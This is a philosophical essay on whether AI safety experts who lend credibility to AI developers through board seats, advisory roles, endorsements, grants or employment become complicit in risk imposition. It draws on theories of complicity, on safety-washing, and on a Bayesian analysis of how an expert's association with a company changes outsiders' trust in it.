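# Complicity through legitimation: when AI safety experts lend credibility to AI developers

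## What does it mean to lend credibility to an AI developer?

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker concerned about catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence, recommended a $30 million grant to the AI developer OpenAI. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected the main benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money. A month later Hoffman (2017) argued in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that OpenAI's gain was the visible support of a safety-minded funder, and predicted that later donors would read the grant as an endorsement.

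Arrangements of this kind are common in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent serious harm from AI systems. People who think a technology is dangerous often deal closely with the companies that build it, because those companies make the decisions that matter. Their presence can also legitimate the company, making it appear acceptable or responsible to others. Critics say that this makes the expert complicit, meaning morally responsible for a share in a wrong that someone else commits. On this view, the AI developer is the "principal", the agent who commits the wrong, and the wrong is risk imposition, which means exposing people to a chance of serious harm without their consent. Whether developers commit this wrong is disputed, but an expert who has said in public that the technology might kill everyone is in a weak position to answer the charge by denying the risk.

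### Five ways of lending a name

AI safety experts lend credibility to a developer mainly by taking a board seat, serving as an adviser, publicly endorsing or recommending the company, or making an influence-seeking grant, whose main purpose is to gain a say in the recipient's decisions. Working for the company also lends it credibility, but less directly. Each of these acts reaches a different audience and suggests something different about the company.

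Investors, regulators, journalists and staff can find out who sits on a company's board. A safety expert's presence there suggests to them that someone alarmed by the technology is watching from inside and would object if things went badly, even if the expert doesn't seem to like the company. This reassures them more than praise would, but it depends on assumptions that outsiders can rarely check, such as that the director sees the relevant information and would speak up after losing a vote.

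An adviser has no vote in a company's decisions. When Elon Musk launched the AI company xAI in July 2023, its website named Dan Hendrycks as an adviser (Fortune, 2023). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that had that spring published a statement, signed by the heads of several leading AI companies, calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. VentureBeat took the appointment as the clearest sign yet that the four most famous AI laboratories were bringing such ideas to the mainstream public. It inferred what xAI cared about from a name on a website, without knowing what Hendrycks would advise or whether anyone would listen. The terms of his post may have made the appointment more credible. He takes a symbolic salary of one dollar and holds no equity, according to SCAI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025), a contributor profile from April of that year. This removes the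 suspicion that xAI paid for his name, and probably makes his name more valuable to the company.

A public endorsement conveys a judgement of a developer more explicitly than serving as its director or adviser does. Job-seekers and donors hear that judgement when a researcher tells a newspaper that the developer is more careful than its rivals, or when a careers adviser steers graduates towards its vacancies. The endorser can also limit the claim, which a director or adviser cannot do merely by holding the post. But listeners easily forget the limits. A developer can be more careful than its rivals even if the whole industry is reckless, and a listener may remember only that it was called careful.

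The audience for an influence-seeking grant is mostly other donors and people deciding which organisations deserve their effort. In the comments under Hoffman's post, one reader objected that they could think of nobody who had concluded from the grant that OpenAI must be serious about safety. Hoffman replied that the worry was about newcomers a year later, who would see OpenAI funded alongside the field's other organisations as part of a safety programme and take this for a consensus. Neither had data, but in 2023 VentureBeat listed the grant among OpenAI's ties to effective altruism, the philanthropic movement to which Open Philanthropy belonged. This is evidence that outsiders remembered the association, though the article treated it as a sign of allegiance, not of safety.

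Employment is a weaker signal, because people take jobs for many reasons and a large company hires thousands. The signal is stronger when the recruit is well known or when many safety researchers join the same company. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who left Open Philanthropy for the AI developer Anthropic in November 2025, accepted that his choice sent a signal. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he wrote that he felt more comfortable working there than at some competitors because of Anthropic's attitude to safety, but he declined to endorse everything the company had done or said.

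### Safety-washing and its relatives

The most common name for the abuse of such signals is safety-washing. *Beware safety-washing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines it as misleading people into thinking that a product is safe or that safety is a big priority for a company. A company might pick whichever notion of safety suits it, or use the word for something else, such as a chatbot's politeness. It might start a safety team and show it to journalists, but give it little power. According to the post, safety-washing leads people to work for or finance projects they would otherwise avoid, lets everyone else relax too early, and removes a reason for the company to improve, because it already has the approval that improvement would have earned.

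The pattern is older than AI. In the standard example of greenwashing, hotels asked guests to reuse their towels for the sake of the environment and saved on laundry. Sellers of meat and eggs do something similar with pictures of rustic farms. The post cites a food marketing firm's survey in which more than half of consumers said that claims about animal welfare or naturalness made them more likely to buy a product. Stated intentions are weak evidence of what people actually buy, but they suggest why such easy claims can be worth making.

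Ethics-washing, the most closely related practice, is aimed at lawmakers, whereas greenwashing is aimed mainly at customers. *Ethics as an escape from regulation* (Wagner, 2018), which credits the term to a May 2018 talk by Chris Marsden, described ethics as the "easy" option for governments unable or unwilling to regulate. Thomas Metzinger, one of four philosophers on the European Commission's 52-member expert group on AI, defined ethics-washing as cultivating ethical debate in order to delay, avoid or replace binding rules (Metzinger, 2019). *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (Green, 2021) links it to co-optation, in which an institution adopts parts of its critics' programme, and often wins their support, without giving them any power to decide. A board seat does give some of that power, but an advisory post usually does not.

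Since then the vocabulary has moved from ethics to safety, at least at OpenAI. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) counted words in 424 articles on the company's website from 2015 to mid-2025. Only 16 articles used "ethics" or a variant of it. In 2024 the word appeared seven times, while "safe" or "safety" appeared 687 times. The paper concludes that OpenAI engages in significant ethics-washing, but word counts can't establish that, because a company that talked constantly about safety because it cared about it would produce the same counts. The counts do show which kind of reputation OpenAI has chosen to cultivate, and so which kind of expert could add to it.

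A company can mislead the public through honest people. Google employed Timnit Gebru and Meg Mitchell to lead a team on ethical AI, and advertised its concern for ethics. When they co-wrote a paper on the harms of large language models, which are central to Google's business, Google tried to make the authors retract it and later fired both women, as Green recounts. The team may have reassured the public about Google, but its leaders had not lied about their work.

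In *When There's no Fun in Funding*, Herzog, Hoijtink and colleagues describe two experts whose names or presence lend credibility to other people's work. "Sarah", whose story is based on a real one, is a legal scholar who refuses to be ethics adviser to a surveillance project and explains why. She later discovers that the applicants listed her as adviser anyway and won the funding. "Adam" takes a doctoral post on the responsible use of AI in government because the team promises to carry out his recommendations, but his colleagues dismiss or ignore them. Sarah did nothing to lend her name and tried to take it back, so it is hard to see how she could be blamed. Adam also began in good faith, but he now knows that his role is only for show, so he is responsible for choosing to stay. Many experts will be in neither position because, as Herzog and her co-authors point out, they may not be able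 to see that their involvement is being used for ethics washing.

An expert's association with a company gives it "cover" when it leads outsiders to trust the company more than its conduct warrants. This can happen without anyone intending to deceive, because outsiders may overestimate how much an adviser can do. If the company is as careful as the expert's presence suggests, the added trust is deserved and isn't cover. Critics who overlook this possibility engage in what *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (Bietti, 2020) calls "ethics bashing", the habit of treating all ethical work around technology companies as a façade.

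### In what sense legitimation is "non-causal"

Most discussion of complicity concerns people whose acts help cause a wrong, such as the engineers who train a model, the investors who pay for it and the firms that supply its chips. Legitimation is non-causal in the sense that an expert who merely lets a developer print their name supplies no money, labour or technology, and the company could build the same system without the expert's name.

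The word is a little misleading because it can suggest that lending one's name has no effects. If an expert's name persuades a gifted engineer to apply, an investor to stop worrying, or a legislator to leave the matter for another year, the expert has changed what happens by changing what other people believe. This could fairly be called an indirect causal contribution. Whether such changes in belief occur, and how large they are, is an empirical question. Whether the expert would bear any responsibility if they came to nothing is a separate, philosophical question, on which theories of complicity disagree.

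Few real arrangements lend only credibility. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant also provided $30 million. An employee supplies labour, and even safety work may make a product easier to sell. A director's vote can speed up a project. The purest example would be an endorsement from someone with no other dealings with the company, or an adviser whom nobody consults. An argument that holds for such a person may need changing before it applies to Open Philanthropy.

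### Three different complaints

People who object to an expert's tie with an AI developer may have any of three things in mind.

The complaint may be that lending credibility expresses approval of a wrong. If a company is gambling with other people's lives, praising it shows those people a kind of disrespect, whether or not anyone believes the praise. An expert can partly answer this complaint by disagreeing with the company in public. When Carlsmith joined Anthropic, he said publicly that he was more worried about misaligned AI (systems whose goals diverge from those their makers intended) than seemed typical there, and that he might prefer to push harder on regulation.

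Or they may mean that the act joins the expert to the wrongdoer. Disagreeing in public doesn't answer this objection, because a director who votes against releasing a dangerous system and loses still belongs to the body that released it. The expert has to argue either that the company does no wrong or that a dissenting member doesn't share in what the others do.

The remaining complaint is that outsiders end up trusting the company too much. Carlsmith concedes that safety-minded staff may signal "an inaccurate degree of endorsement" and so promote "wrongful amounts of trust". Unlike the other two complaints, this one depends on what outsiders come to believe and how the company behaves, so evidence about either could refute it.

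An expert may be accused of joining a company, approving of it, or lending it credibility, and one complaint can apply without the others. A secret adviser joins the company but lends it no credibility, because nobody knows about the role. A columnist who praises the company approves of it without joining. Sarah neither approved nor joined, yet her name may well have reassured the reviewers who funded the project. Proving or rebutting one complaint therefore doesn't settle the other two.

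### What the expert hopes to gain

Experts who enter these arrangements generally hope to make the company safer. Open Philanthropy reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would quite likely have far more influence over events than organisations that worked only on reducing risk. It wanted to influence how OpenAI handled safety and governance. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and argue for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Carlsmith observes that developers can do some things better than outsiders, such as sharing credible evidence of danger and setting an example in how to test for it. If that is right, an expert who stays away to avoid complicity may leave those decisions to people who worry less about the danger.

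Open Philanthropy also hoped that AI developers would lend credibility to safety work. It thought leading AI companies were essential for raising the profile and legitimacy of work on AI risk, which many researchers then regarded as eccentric. VentureBeat's article on the Hendrycks appointment fits that hope, since it presented the idea of existential risk as gaining ground through xAI at least as much as it presented xAI as gaining respectability.

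It is less clear whether an expert can influence a developer without giving it cover. Hoffman saw no large hidden downside to advice alone, since OpenAI simply asking Karnofsky to come and talk would have been a transfer of knowledge. But a donation and a board seat looked to Hoffman like a trade of visible support for some influence over OpenAI's direction. One commenter suggested instead that OpenAI valued Karnofsky's input enough to give the seat away, and charged for it only to make refusing other organisations easier. In that case, OpenAI would still have received cover, though nobody bargained over it.

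## Can someone be complicit in a harm without causing it?

Suppose an expert's name on a developer's website has no effect on anyone, and the developer builds the system it would have built anyway. Critics may still feel that the expert has a share in what the company does. The best-known expression of this feeling is the novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn's remark that the lie may come into the world, and even dominate it, "but not through me". Gardner (2007), in *Complicity and Causality*, found the remark puzzling because it is unclear how a wrong can come through someone who made no difference to it.

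Gardner, a legal philosopher, concluded that someone can't be complicit in a harm without causally contributing to it. Kutz replied in *Causeless complicity* (2007) that they can. Most other accounts fall between these two positions and differ over what must connect the expert to the wrong when there is no causal link.

### Joining in without making a difference

Christopher Kutz first set out his view in *Complicity* (2000), which discusses the Allied firebombing of Dresden. According to Peter Levine's *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, the raid involved about 1,000 planes, 8,000 crewmen and many thousands more people in planning and support, and it killed perhaps 35,000 civilians in one night. If 999 planes had flown, just as many people would have died, so each airman can truthfully say that he made no difference. Yet he seems to have a connection with those deaths that someone at home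 in Iowa lacks. Levine thinks that nobody should accuse the airman of homicide, but that he owes regret, remembrance and some self-examination.

The book explains this connection by the principle that people are accountable for what others do when they intentionally participate in it, regardless of how much difference they make. Katz (2023), in *Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Individual Causal Efficacy*, argues that participants must have overlapping ideas of a shared goal, and that each must voluntarily do something that aims to contribute a part towards it. They needn't like the goal. An airman who thinks a raid is wrong, but flies because he fears a dishonourable discharge, still participates. The act needn't be useful either. It can follow the group's norms, as when an IBM employee wears a dark suit, or express membership, as voting does. Posing for a company photograph could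 therefore count as participation.

In the 2007 article, Kutz turned to accomplices in criminal law, and his main example is a case of lending credibility. After the attacks of September 2001, lawyers at the US Justice Department wrote memoranda arguing that laws against torture didn't protect large categories of detainees. The memoranda gave the administration "political cover" and interrogators a possible defence in court. Much of the abuse would probably have happened even if the lawyers had refused. Kutz holds them responsible anyway, because such advice could have made a difference. In his view, causation matters when lawmakers decide which kinds of act to punish, since those acts tend to make crime more likely. A prosecutor then doesn't need to show that a particular act had any effect.

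Some court decisions fit this view. In a New Zealand case, a man named Larkin overheard people at a party planning to rob a liquor store and, without telling them, went to stand watch outside. The appeal court found that he had arrived too late to be an accomplice to the burglary. If he had come in time, his help would have been enough to make him one, even though the burglars didn't know about it and might never have needed it. Encouragement is slightly different because the criminal has to notice it, but Kutz argues that it need not work. He holds that someone who urges on a burglar is an accomplice even if the burglar had already decided, or thinks less of the idea on hearing who supports it.

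Like the government lawyers, safety experts offer a professional reputation that makes someone else's conduct look acceptable. However, the lawyers wrote opinions approving that conduct, while an adviser who thinks a project is a mistake has not approved it. This difference matters because Kutz ties complicity to the accomplice's state of mind. The dominant American rule requires a purpose of promoting the crime, while English law has accepted knowledge that one's act will tend to help. The adviser knows that her work will tend to help the project, but that is not her purpose. *Individual Complicity in Collective Wrongdoing* (Lawson, 2011) would make it easier to accuse her, since it widens Kutz's principle so that knowing participation is enough.

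The view that an intention to take part can make someone liable is harder to accept when the intention has no effects. In earlier work defending a version of this view, Bazargan-Forward imagined a bank robbery in which the lookout falls asleep and the robbers kill two witnesses. Most people would say the lookout shares the blame. But the robbers presumably felt safer because they thought someone was watching, so her agreeing to take part had an effect. Now suppose everyone, including the lookout, knows in advance that she will sleep through the robbery, and that the others would go ahead just as readily without her. Then it is hard to see what she has done wrong beyond failing to call the police.

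The same is true of a firing squad. A shooter who doesn't know that his rifle holds a blank has tried to kill the victim and has put him in danger. If the shooter knew that his rifle couldn't fire, and his presence didn't encourage the others, he looks more like a bystander who wanted the victim dead. So perhaps the intention seemed incriminating only because it usually comes with a contribution to the harm, a risk of contributing to it, or a failure to prevent it.

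This objection is strong where the consequences for the accused are severe. The robbery example was meant to test whether someone could permissibly kill the lookout to save the witnesses, and an idle intention seems too little to justify that. The objection is much weaker against the milder accountability that Levine describes, and critics of safety experts mostly ask only that the expert explain herself, speak up or resign. Purely idle participation is also probably rare in these cases, because a company has little reason to advertise a name it knows to be useless.

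### What counts as a contribution

On Gardner's view, principals and accomplices both make a difference to the world, but accomplices do so through principals. For example, someone who hires a hitman causes the killing, because it happens as a consequence of the payment, but only the hitman is the killer. The client is responsible as an accomplice, which doesn't take away the hitman's responsibility. Encouragement must also make a difference to count as complicity. If it has no effect on the wrongdoer, it is a failed attempt at complicity, just as a shot that misses is a failed attempt at murder, though it may still be wrong.

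Unneeded help is the difficult case for this account. An example is a burglar who uses tools that someone lent him, although he would have got in without them. Gardner considers a similar problem, an arms dealer who says that if he doesn't sell the weapons, somebody else will. Even if the dealer is right that total sales would stay the same, he has added his own deals and removed his competitors', and these don't cancel out, because he has to justify only his own. He can appeal to the deals he prevented only if he sold arms in order to prevent them, which arms dealers don't do. Likewise, the person who lent the tools added a burglary that she contributed to, and the fact that a different burglary would have happened without her doesn't justify her contribution.

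Gardner and Kutz therefore agree more than their titles suggest. Both would condemn someone whose help the wrongdoer used but could have done without. They disagree about help that has no effect on the wrongdoer's act, such as Larkin's unnoticed watch, and about encouragement that the wrongdoer hears and ignores. Gardner also offers critics of safety experts two other arguments. First, failing to prevent a wrong can be complicity, though often it isn't, because people are usually better placed to control their own conduct than other people's. Second, he allows in a footnote that associating with wrongdoers could be a wrong in its own right, which the associate commits as a principal.

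In the 2017 précis of their book *On complicity and compromise*, Chiara Lepora, of Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin define complicity as a secondary contribution "of a causal (or potentially causal) sort" to someone else's wrong. A back-up assassin is therefore complicit even if the first assassin succeeds, because the murder would have depended on him if the first had missed. On their account, people who carry out a wrong together are co-principals, which is more than being complicit, and people whose involvement is causally inert are less than complicit.

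Joseph Reagle's summary, *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, lists four kinds of involvement that can fall short of complicity because they don't contribute to the wrong: connivance (tacitly assenting to it), condoning (forgiving it), consorting (keeping the wrongdoer's company) and contiguity (mere physical closeness). An adviser's name on a website looks like consorting. But any of the four becomes complicity once it contributes. If criminals offend again because they know that a neighbour won't report them, the neighbour's connivance has helped. So whether people who lend their names are complicit depends on whether doing so contributes, or might contribute, to the wrong.

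Reagle also gives the formula by which Lepora and Goodin weigh an accomplice's blame:

CB = (RF × BF × CF) + (RF × SP)

CB is the accomplice's blame for complicity. RF, the responsibility factor, depends on whether she acted voluntarily, knew that she was contributing, and knew that the principal's act was wrong. BF is how bad that act was. CF, the contribution factor, depends on how central and how reversible her contribution was, how close it was to the harm, and when she made it. It also depends on her part in making the plan and her readiness to follow it. SP is how far she shared the principal's purpose. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint is complicit but blameless, because his responsibility factor is zero.

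The first term matters most for safety experts, since they rarely share the purpose they are accused of serving. For example, if an expert has a responsibility factor of 1 and a contribution of only 0.01 to a wrong whose badness is 1,000, her blame is 10. Someone with the same responsibility factor and a contribution of 0.5 to a fraud whose badness is 10 has a blame of 5. The factors have no natural units, so the formula can't measure anyone's guilt, but it explains why critics care about tiny contributions when human extinction is the danger. Under the formula, expertise also increases blame, because a person who has spent years explaining what is wrong with a technology can't plead ignorance of it.

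The second term includes neither badness nor contribution, so by the formula alone, a sympathiser who did nothing would be to blame. The contribution test has to come first, as it does in Reagle's summary, where there is no complicity if the contribution factor is zero.

Katz defends Lepora and Goodin's definition by showing how little it takes to contribute to a harm. In Katz's example, ten thousand strangers each throw a rock at one man, all the rocks hit him, and any ten would have killed him. No single throw was necessary, yet each belongs to the set of throws that killed him. Katz applies the same reasoning to a shopper who buys one dress from a vast retailer that sells clothes made by slaves.

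A footnote in the same article describes a case similar to that of safety experts. An agency gives a government money earmarked for the arts while the government carries out ethnic cleansing elsewhere in the country. The gift may lend legitimacy to everything the government does, and Katz suggests that this can count as a causal contribution to the cleansing. Someone can therefore believe that complicity always requires a causal contribution and still think that lending credibility makes people complicit. But Katz admits that when many others have already secured a result, a further contribution may be very small, and the reason to avoid making it may be weak. One signature among hundreds on an open letter is a small contribution, while the only safety expert on a board of seven probably contributes more.

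### Authorising what someone else does

Bazargan-Forward (2017), in *Complicity*, thinks that we don't need a special theory to explain why most accomplices are liable. A woman who wants an enemy dead might ask a friend to kill him, believing there is a 60 percent chance that the friend will do it. Or she might build a killing machine that works 60 percent of the time. If the enemy dies, she is liable in both cases because she culpably caused his death, even though in the first case another person killed him.

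Causation still can't explain some cases. Suppose a villain announces that she is raising money to hire an assassin. Hundreds of criminals send small sums that add up to far more than she needs, and one man's donation is never spent. He is still liable for the murder. In Bazargan-Forward's view, this is because he gave on the understanding that the villain would use the fund to hire the assassin. He made her his agent by accepting her promise, and people can be liable for what their agents foreseeably do at their request.

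In a less violent example, authorisation plays no causal role at all. A disabled man asks an acquaintance to clean his front yard. Before she gets round to it, she drives past an untidy yard and cleans it because she can't stand the sight, not realising that it is his. She carelessly ruins the neighbour's prized orchids while doing so. The request had no influence on what she did, but Bazargan-Forward holds that the man owes the neighbour something because she did what he had asked her to do. This verdict is easy to doubt, since she would have ruined the orchids even if the two had never spoken. Anyone who doubts it will probably want a causal explanation of the assassination fund case too.

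Authorisation comes in degrees on this account. It is stronger if the parties think of themselves as acting for one another, if the stakes are high, or if the agreement is formal. An ordinary endorsement hardly involves it, because someone who praises a developer hasn't asked it to build anything. A person who lets the company print her name has authorised it to present her as associated with it, so she may be answerable for a misleading impression without being answerable for the AI system. Influence-seeking grants look more like the assassination fund, since the money is given on an understanding about its use. But a safety-minded funder usually means the money for safety work, and has authorised the developer's risky work only if the understanding covered that too.

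### When silence looks like approval

The accounts so far begin with something the accomplice does, but *Silence as Complicity and Action as Silence* (Donohue, 2024) begins with someone who stays silent. Benedict, a corporate director, knows that his company is doing serious wrong but says nothing to his fellow directors, the regulators or the press. If speaking would have changed nothing and he has no wish to help, accounts based on cause or intention struggle to explain why he seems complicit.

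Donohue's explanation is that people have duties concerning what others believe and decide. Someone who fails in such a duty with regard to another person's wrongful act is complicit in that act if it takes place. One of these duties is to take reasonable care not to create or confirm false beliefs through words or actions. For example, a woman who knowingly drives a bank robber to the bank acts as though robbing it were permissible, whatever she privately thinks.

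This account comes closest to what critics of safety experts have in mind, because cover consists of unwarranted trust that the expert's conduct helps to produce. Its hardest cases also resemble the critics' hardest cases. Donohue considers the driver complicit even if she spends the whole journey explaining why robbery is wrong, but grants that other people don't. Another woman says nothing when a friend tells her about an affair, but the two have already talked at length about why cheating is wrong. Those conversations seem to fulfil her duty and free her of complicity. A dissenter who stays at a company resembles both women, because she has said what she thinks but still contributes to its work.

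However, failing to correct a false belief might be a separate wrong that doesn't make anyone complicit in what the company does. Donohue takes a version of this objection seriously, and replies that when it is unclear whether someone has failed in the duty, it tends to be unclear whether she is complicit. This is weak support, because cases that are unclear in one respect are often unclear in others. The account also leaves the content of these duties mostly open, so it is a more reliable guide to where to look for complicity than to who is guilty.

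The business ethicist Florian Wettstein proposes narrower conditions in *The Duty to Protect* (Wettstein, 2010), which concerns multinational companies that operate under abusive governments. He takes complicity of any kind to require knowledge, and usually substantial support as well, though the support needn't be indispensable and the company needn't mean any harm. He counts silence as complicity only if others can reasonably interpret it as approval. This requires the silent party to have enough authority or influence over the wrongdoer that speaking up could be expected to have some effect. A company on which the government depends may therefore be complicit through its silence, while a frightened villager is not. His example is the sponsors of the 2008 Beijing Olympics, whom the campaign group Dream for Darfur accused of silent complicity because they didn't press China over its support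 for the Sudanese government.

If these conditions apply to individual experts as well as companies, they create a problem for anyone who defends a board seat by the influence it brings. The more influence an expert has, the more her silence counts as approval. She can avoid the charge of complicity by saying that nobody at the company listens to her, but then she loses her usual reason for being on the board. It is unclear whether an expert who objects only in private still counts as silent. Under one definition that Wettstein quotes, companies are expected to raise abuses "with the appropriate authorities", which suggests that private objections could be enough if they reach the right people.

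Wettstein also quotes a description of an "approving spectator" whose presence encourages wrongdoers because they respect him. The idea comes from criminal law. In 1998 the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Anto Furundžija, who commanded a special military police unit in Bosnia. He had kept questioning a detained woman while another soldier raped her, and the judges found that his presence and his questions had encouraged the attacker. They held that practical assistance, encouragement or moral support can amount to aiding a crime if it has a substantial effect on the crime. *Neutral Business Assistance and the Limits of Complicity Under International Criminal Law* gives the same "substantial effect" requirement for companies that supply ordinary goods to abusive regimes.

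The Furundžija judges drew on two German cases from after the Second World War. In one, a longtime Nazi had been present for part of the time while others wrecked a synagogue, and the court convicted him because his status in the party encouraged them. In the other, a man in civilian clothes had followed a parade that humiliated two political opponents, and the court acquitted him because he had no authority that could have encouraged anyone. In 1999 the same tribunal applied the doctrine to Zlatko Aleksovski, who ran a prison at Kaonik in Bosnia. He had been present while guards mistreated detainees, and the judges reasoned that, because he was in charge, the guards would take his silence as a sign of support.

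These were atrocities, and the comparison with AI developers concerns only how a person's standing can make their presence a form of help. Even then the comparison is imperfect, because moral support encourages the people who commit the wrong, whereas an expert's credibility mainly reassures outsiders such as regulators and investors. The doctrine fits best when the expert reassures the company's own staff. Engineers who feel uneasy about a project may continue with it because someone they respect, and whose worries they know about, is still on the board.

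### One director under seven accounts

Anna, a hypothetical safety researcher, joined the board of an AI developer because she feared its technology. The company's main project is to train and release a system that she thinks could kill millions of people. She argues and votes against it, but loses six to one. The minutes are confidential. She keeps her seat and lets the company show her photograph on its website, above a line about her work on safety. In this example, the project is wrong and nobody knows what effect the photograph has.

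| Account | Is Anna complicit? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Kutz | Probably, on the book's principle | She knowingly does a director's part in the company, and opposing the goal doesn't undo that. A legal test that requires a purpose of promoting the wrong would clear her. |
| Gardner | Only if she contributed | Her name must have helped the project along, or she must have failed to prevent something that it was her business to prevent. |
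| Lepora and Goodin | Probably, to a small degree | The project could have come to depend on the trust her name attracts. She doesn't share its purpose, which lowers her blame. |
| Bazargan-Forward | Weakly, if at all | She refused to authorise the project, but may have helped appoint the executives who run it. |
| Donohue | Probably | She told her colleagues the truth but lets the public draw a false conclusion from her presence. |
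| Wettstein | Only if her public silence reads as approval | Speaking out must also be likely to affect the company, and her objections in the boardroom may already be enough. |
| Moral support in criminal law | Probably not | Those who know about her vote can't take her presence as approval. Staff who see only the website might. |

Her vote against the project only partly protects her from complicity. Lepora and Goodin would not regard her as a co-principal, since she wasn't one of the directors who adopted the plan as their own, and her vote wasn't among those that passed the motion. But if the board needed her there to reach a quorum, her attendance helped the project even as she opposed it. Her routine work can help it too. If she votes against the project in March and approves the budget that pays for it in June, she has contributed to it in an ordinary sense that doesn't depend on a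 theory of legitimation.

The first row of the table depends on how one describes the group Anna has joined. The airman's flight was his part of the raid, whereas Anna helps govern a company that does many things. She may share its goal of being well run without sharing the goal of releasing this system. Katz makes a similar point about shoppers, who want a dress and have no interest in the retailer's plan to profit from selling it. Anna is outside the group if it includes only the people working on the project, but if it is the whole company, she belongs to it until she resigns. The participation principle doesn't settle which description is right, though counting the whole company is more plausible when its main business is a single dangerous project.

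If Anna published her vote, nobody could mistake her for a supporter, which would answer both Donohue's charge and Wettstein's. Publishing it would probably also reduce any contribution her name makes to the harm. But if outsiders find a known critic on the board more reassuring than a supporter, her dissent would itself provide cover and would count against her on the causal accounts.

### There must be a wrong to be complicit in

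Each of these accounts bases the accomplice's guilt on something the principal does. Donohue's definition requires the act to be wrong. Under Lepora and Goodin's formula, contributing to an act that isn't bad earns no blame. Kutz goes furthest in the other direction, defending liability for trying to help with a crime that never happens. In a nineteenth-century Alabama case, Judge Tally sent a telegram to stop a warning from reaching a man named Ross, whom Tally's brothers-in-law planned to kill and did. For Kutz, Tally would have been just as committed to the murder if the telegraph line had been broken or Ross had already left town, but even then his brothers-in-law would have been planning a murder.

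Critics accuse AI developers of wrongly imposing a risk of catastrophe, whether or not the catastrophe happens. That makes a causal test of complicity easier to meet. The Alabama court thought it enough that an accomplice deprived the victim of "a single chance of life", even if the victim might not have used it. Kutz objects that taking away a possible escape is not the same as causing a death. He is right about murder, but taking away a possible escape does increase the danger, which is what developers are accused of creating. If an expert's name makes a regulator slightly more likely to leave a reckless project alone, she has added to the risk immediately, whatever happens later.

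Not every risk imposed without consent is a wrong. Drivers and airlines endanger people who never agreed to it, and most of us accept this because the risks are small, the benefits are widely shared and the law sets limits. The same might be true of an AI developer. If so, there is no wrongful endangerment for Anna to be complicit in, even if her name helps the developer and an accident happens. She might still deserve criticism for going along with something she believed to be wrong. She could also have helped mislead outsiders into trusting the company too much, because a company can keep its risks within acceptable limits and still be less careful than her presence suggests.

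A harder case is a developer that creates danger but lowers the total. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if the developer stays out of the field, because reckless rivals would lead it. If the developer takes part, the chance falls to 8 percent, of which 3 points come from its own system. If only the total matters, the developer benefits people and there is no wrong for Anna to share. But if people have a claim against each company that endangers them, the developer still has to justify the 3 points.

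Gardner's treatment of the arms dealer favours the second view. The rivals' wrongs don't cancel the developer's, and can justify what the developer does only if its aim is to prevent the rivals' wrongs. A company that builds the system for profit and happens to lower the total risk would fail this test. One that builds it to keep more reckless rivals from leading might pass, if that is its real reason and its estimate of the rivals' danger is sound.

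The test applies to Anna separately. She may have joined the board to reduce the danger even if the company builds for profit, so she could have a justification that the company lacks. Gardner is inclined to settle at least some questions of justification before calling anyone an accomplice, so if Anna was justified in joining, she may not be an accomplice. In Reagle's account, Lepora and Goodin hold that a lesser evil is still an evil, so they would say that she is complicit even if she chose the lesser one.

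## How does an expert's association change what others believe about a company?

Anna's photograph gives her company cover only if it leads people to trust the company more than they should. How much they should trust it depends on how bad a company would have to be before Anna refused to join. Her presence is good evidence that the company is careful if she would join only a careful developer, but no evidence if she would join a reckless one just as readily, hoping to restrain it. Either policy can be reasonable, and outsiders can't tell which one she follows.

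### What joining is evidence of

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes this precise. It is simplest in terms of odds, which compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Here the claim is that a company is responsible, and the evidence is that an expert has joined it.

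Suppose, using invented numbers, that outsiders think a company is 40 percent likely to be responsible, or odds of 2 to 3. A selective expert who has the chance to join would do so with probability 0.6 if the company is responsible and 0.1 if it is irresponsible. She is six times as likely to join a responsible company, so the likelihood ratio is 6. If she joins, the odds are multiplied by 6 to become 12 to 3, or 4 to 1, and outsiders should now think the company is 80 percent likely to be responsible.

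An expert who wants influence might join either kind of company with probability 0.5. Then the likelihood ratio is 1, so the odds stay at 2 to 3 and outsiders' estimate should stay at 40 percent.

Counting companies gives the same answer. Of 100 such companies, 40 are responsible and 60 are not. Selective experts would join 24 of the responsible companies and 6 of the others, so 24 of the 30 companies they join are responsible. Influence-seekers would join 20 of the responsible companies and 30 of the others, so 20 of the 50 companies they join are responsible, the same proportion as among all 100.

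Outsiders rarely know whether an expert is selective or seeks influence. If half of experts are of each kind, an expert joins a responsible company with probability 0.55 and an irresponsible one with probability 0.3. The ratio of these probabilities is about 1.8, so outsiders' belief that the company is responsible should rise to 55 percent when an expert joins. The table shows how this result changes with the mix of experts, and how large outsiders' error is if they assume that every expert is selective.

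| Selective experts, as a share of all experts | Likelihood ratio | Belief the evidence supports | Unwarranted trust if outsiders think all experts are selective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 | 80% | none |
| 75% | 2.9 | 66% | 14 points |
| 50% | 1.8 | 55% | 25 points |
| 25% | 1.3 | 47% | 33 points |
| 0% | 1 | 40% | 40 points |

In the bottom row, outsiders mistake influence-seekers for selective experts, so their trust is 40 percentage points too high. They expect 40 of the influence-seekers' 50 companies to be responsible, but only 20 are. Those 20 deserve the trust anyway, but the other 30 gain credibility they don't deserve.

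The more willing experts are to join bad companies to gain influence, the less their joining should reassure anyone. The harm depends on whether the audience knows that experts do this. If it is common knowledge that an expert joined for influence, she lends the company no credibility, because nobody treats her presence as an endorsement. She can make her motives at least partly known by explaining publicly why she joined, as some employees of AI companies have done in writing.

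Influence-seekers also make a selective expert's association less convincing. Once outsiders know that half of experts would join almost any company, a selective expert who joins one can raise their belief that it is careful only to 55 percent, although her own standards would justify 80 percent. This makes it harder for a careful company to prove that it is careful.

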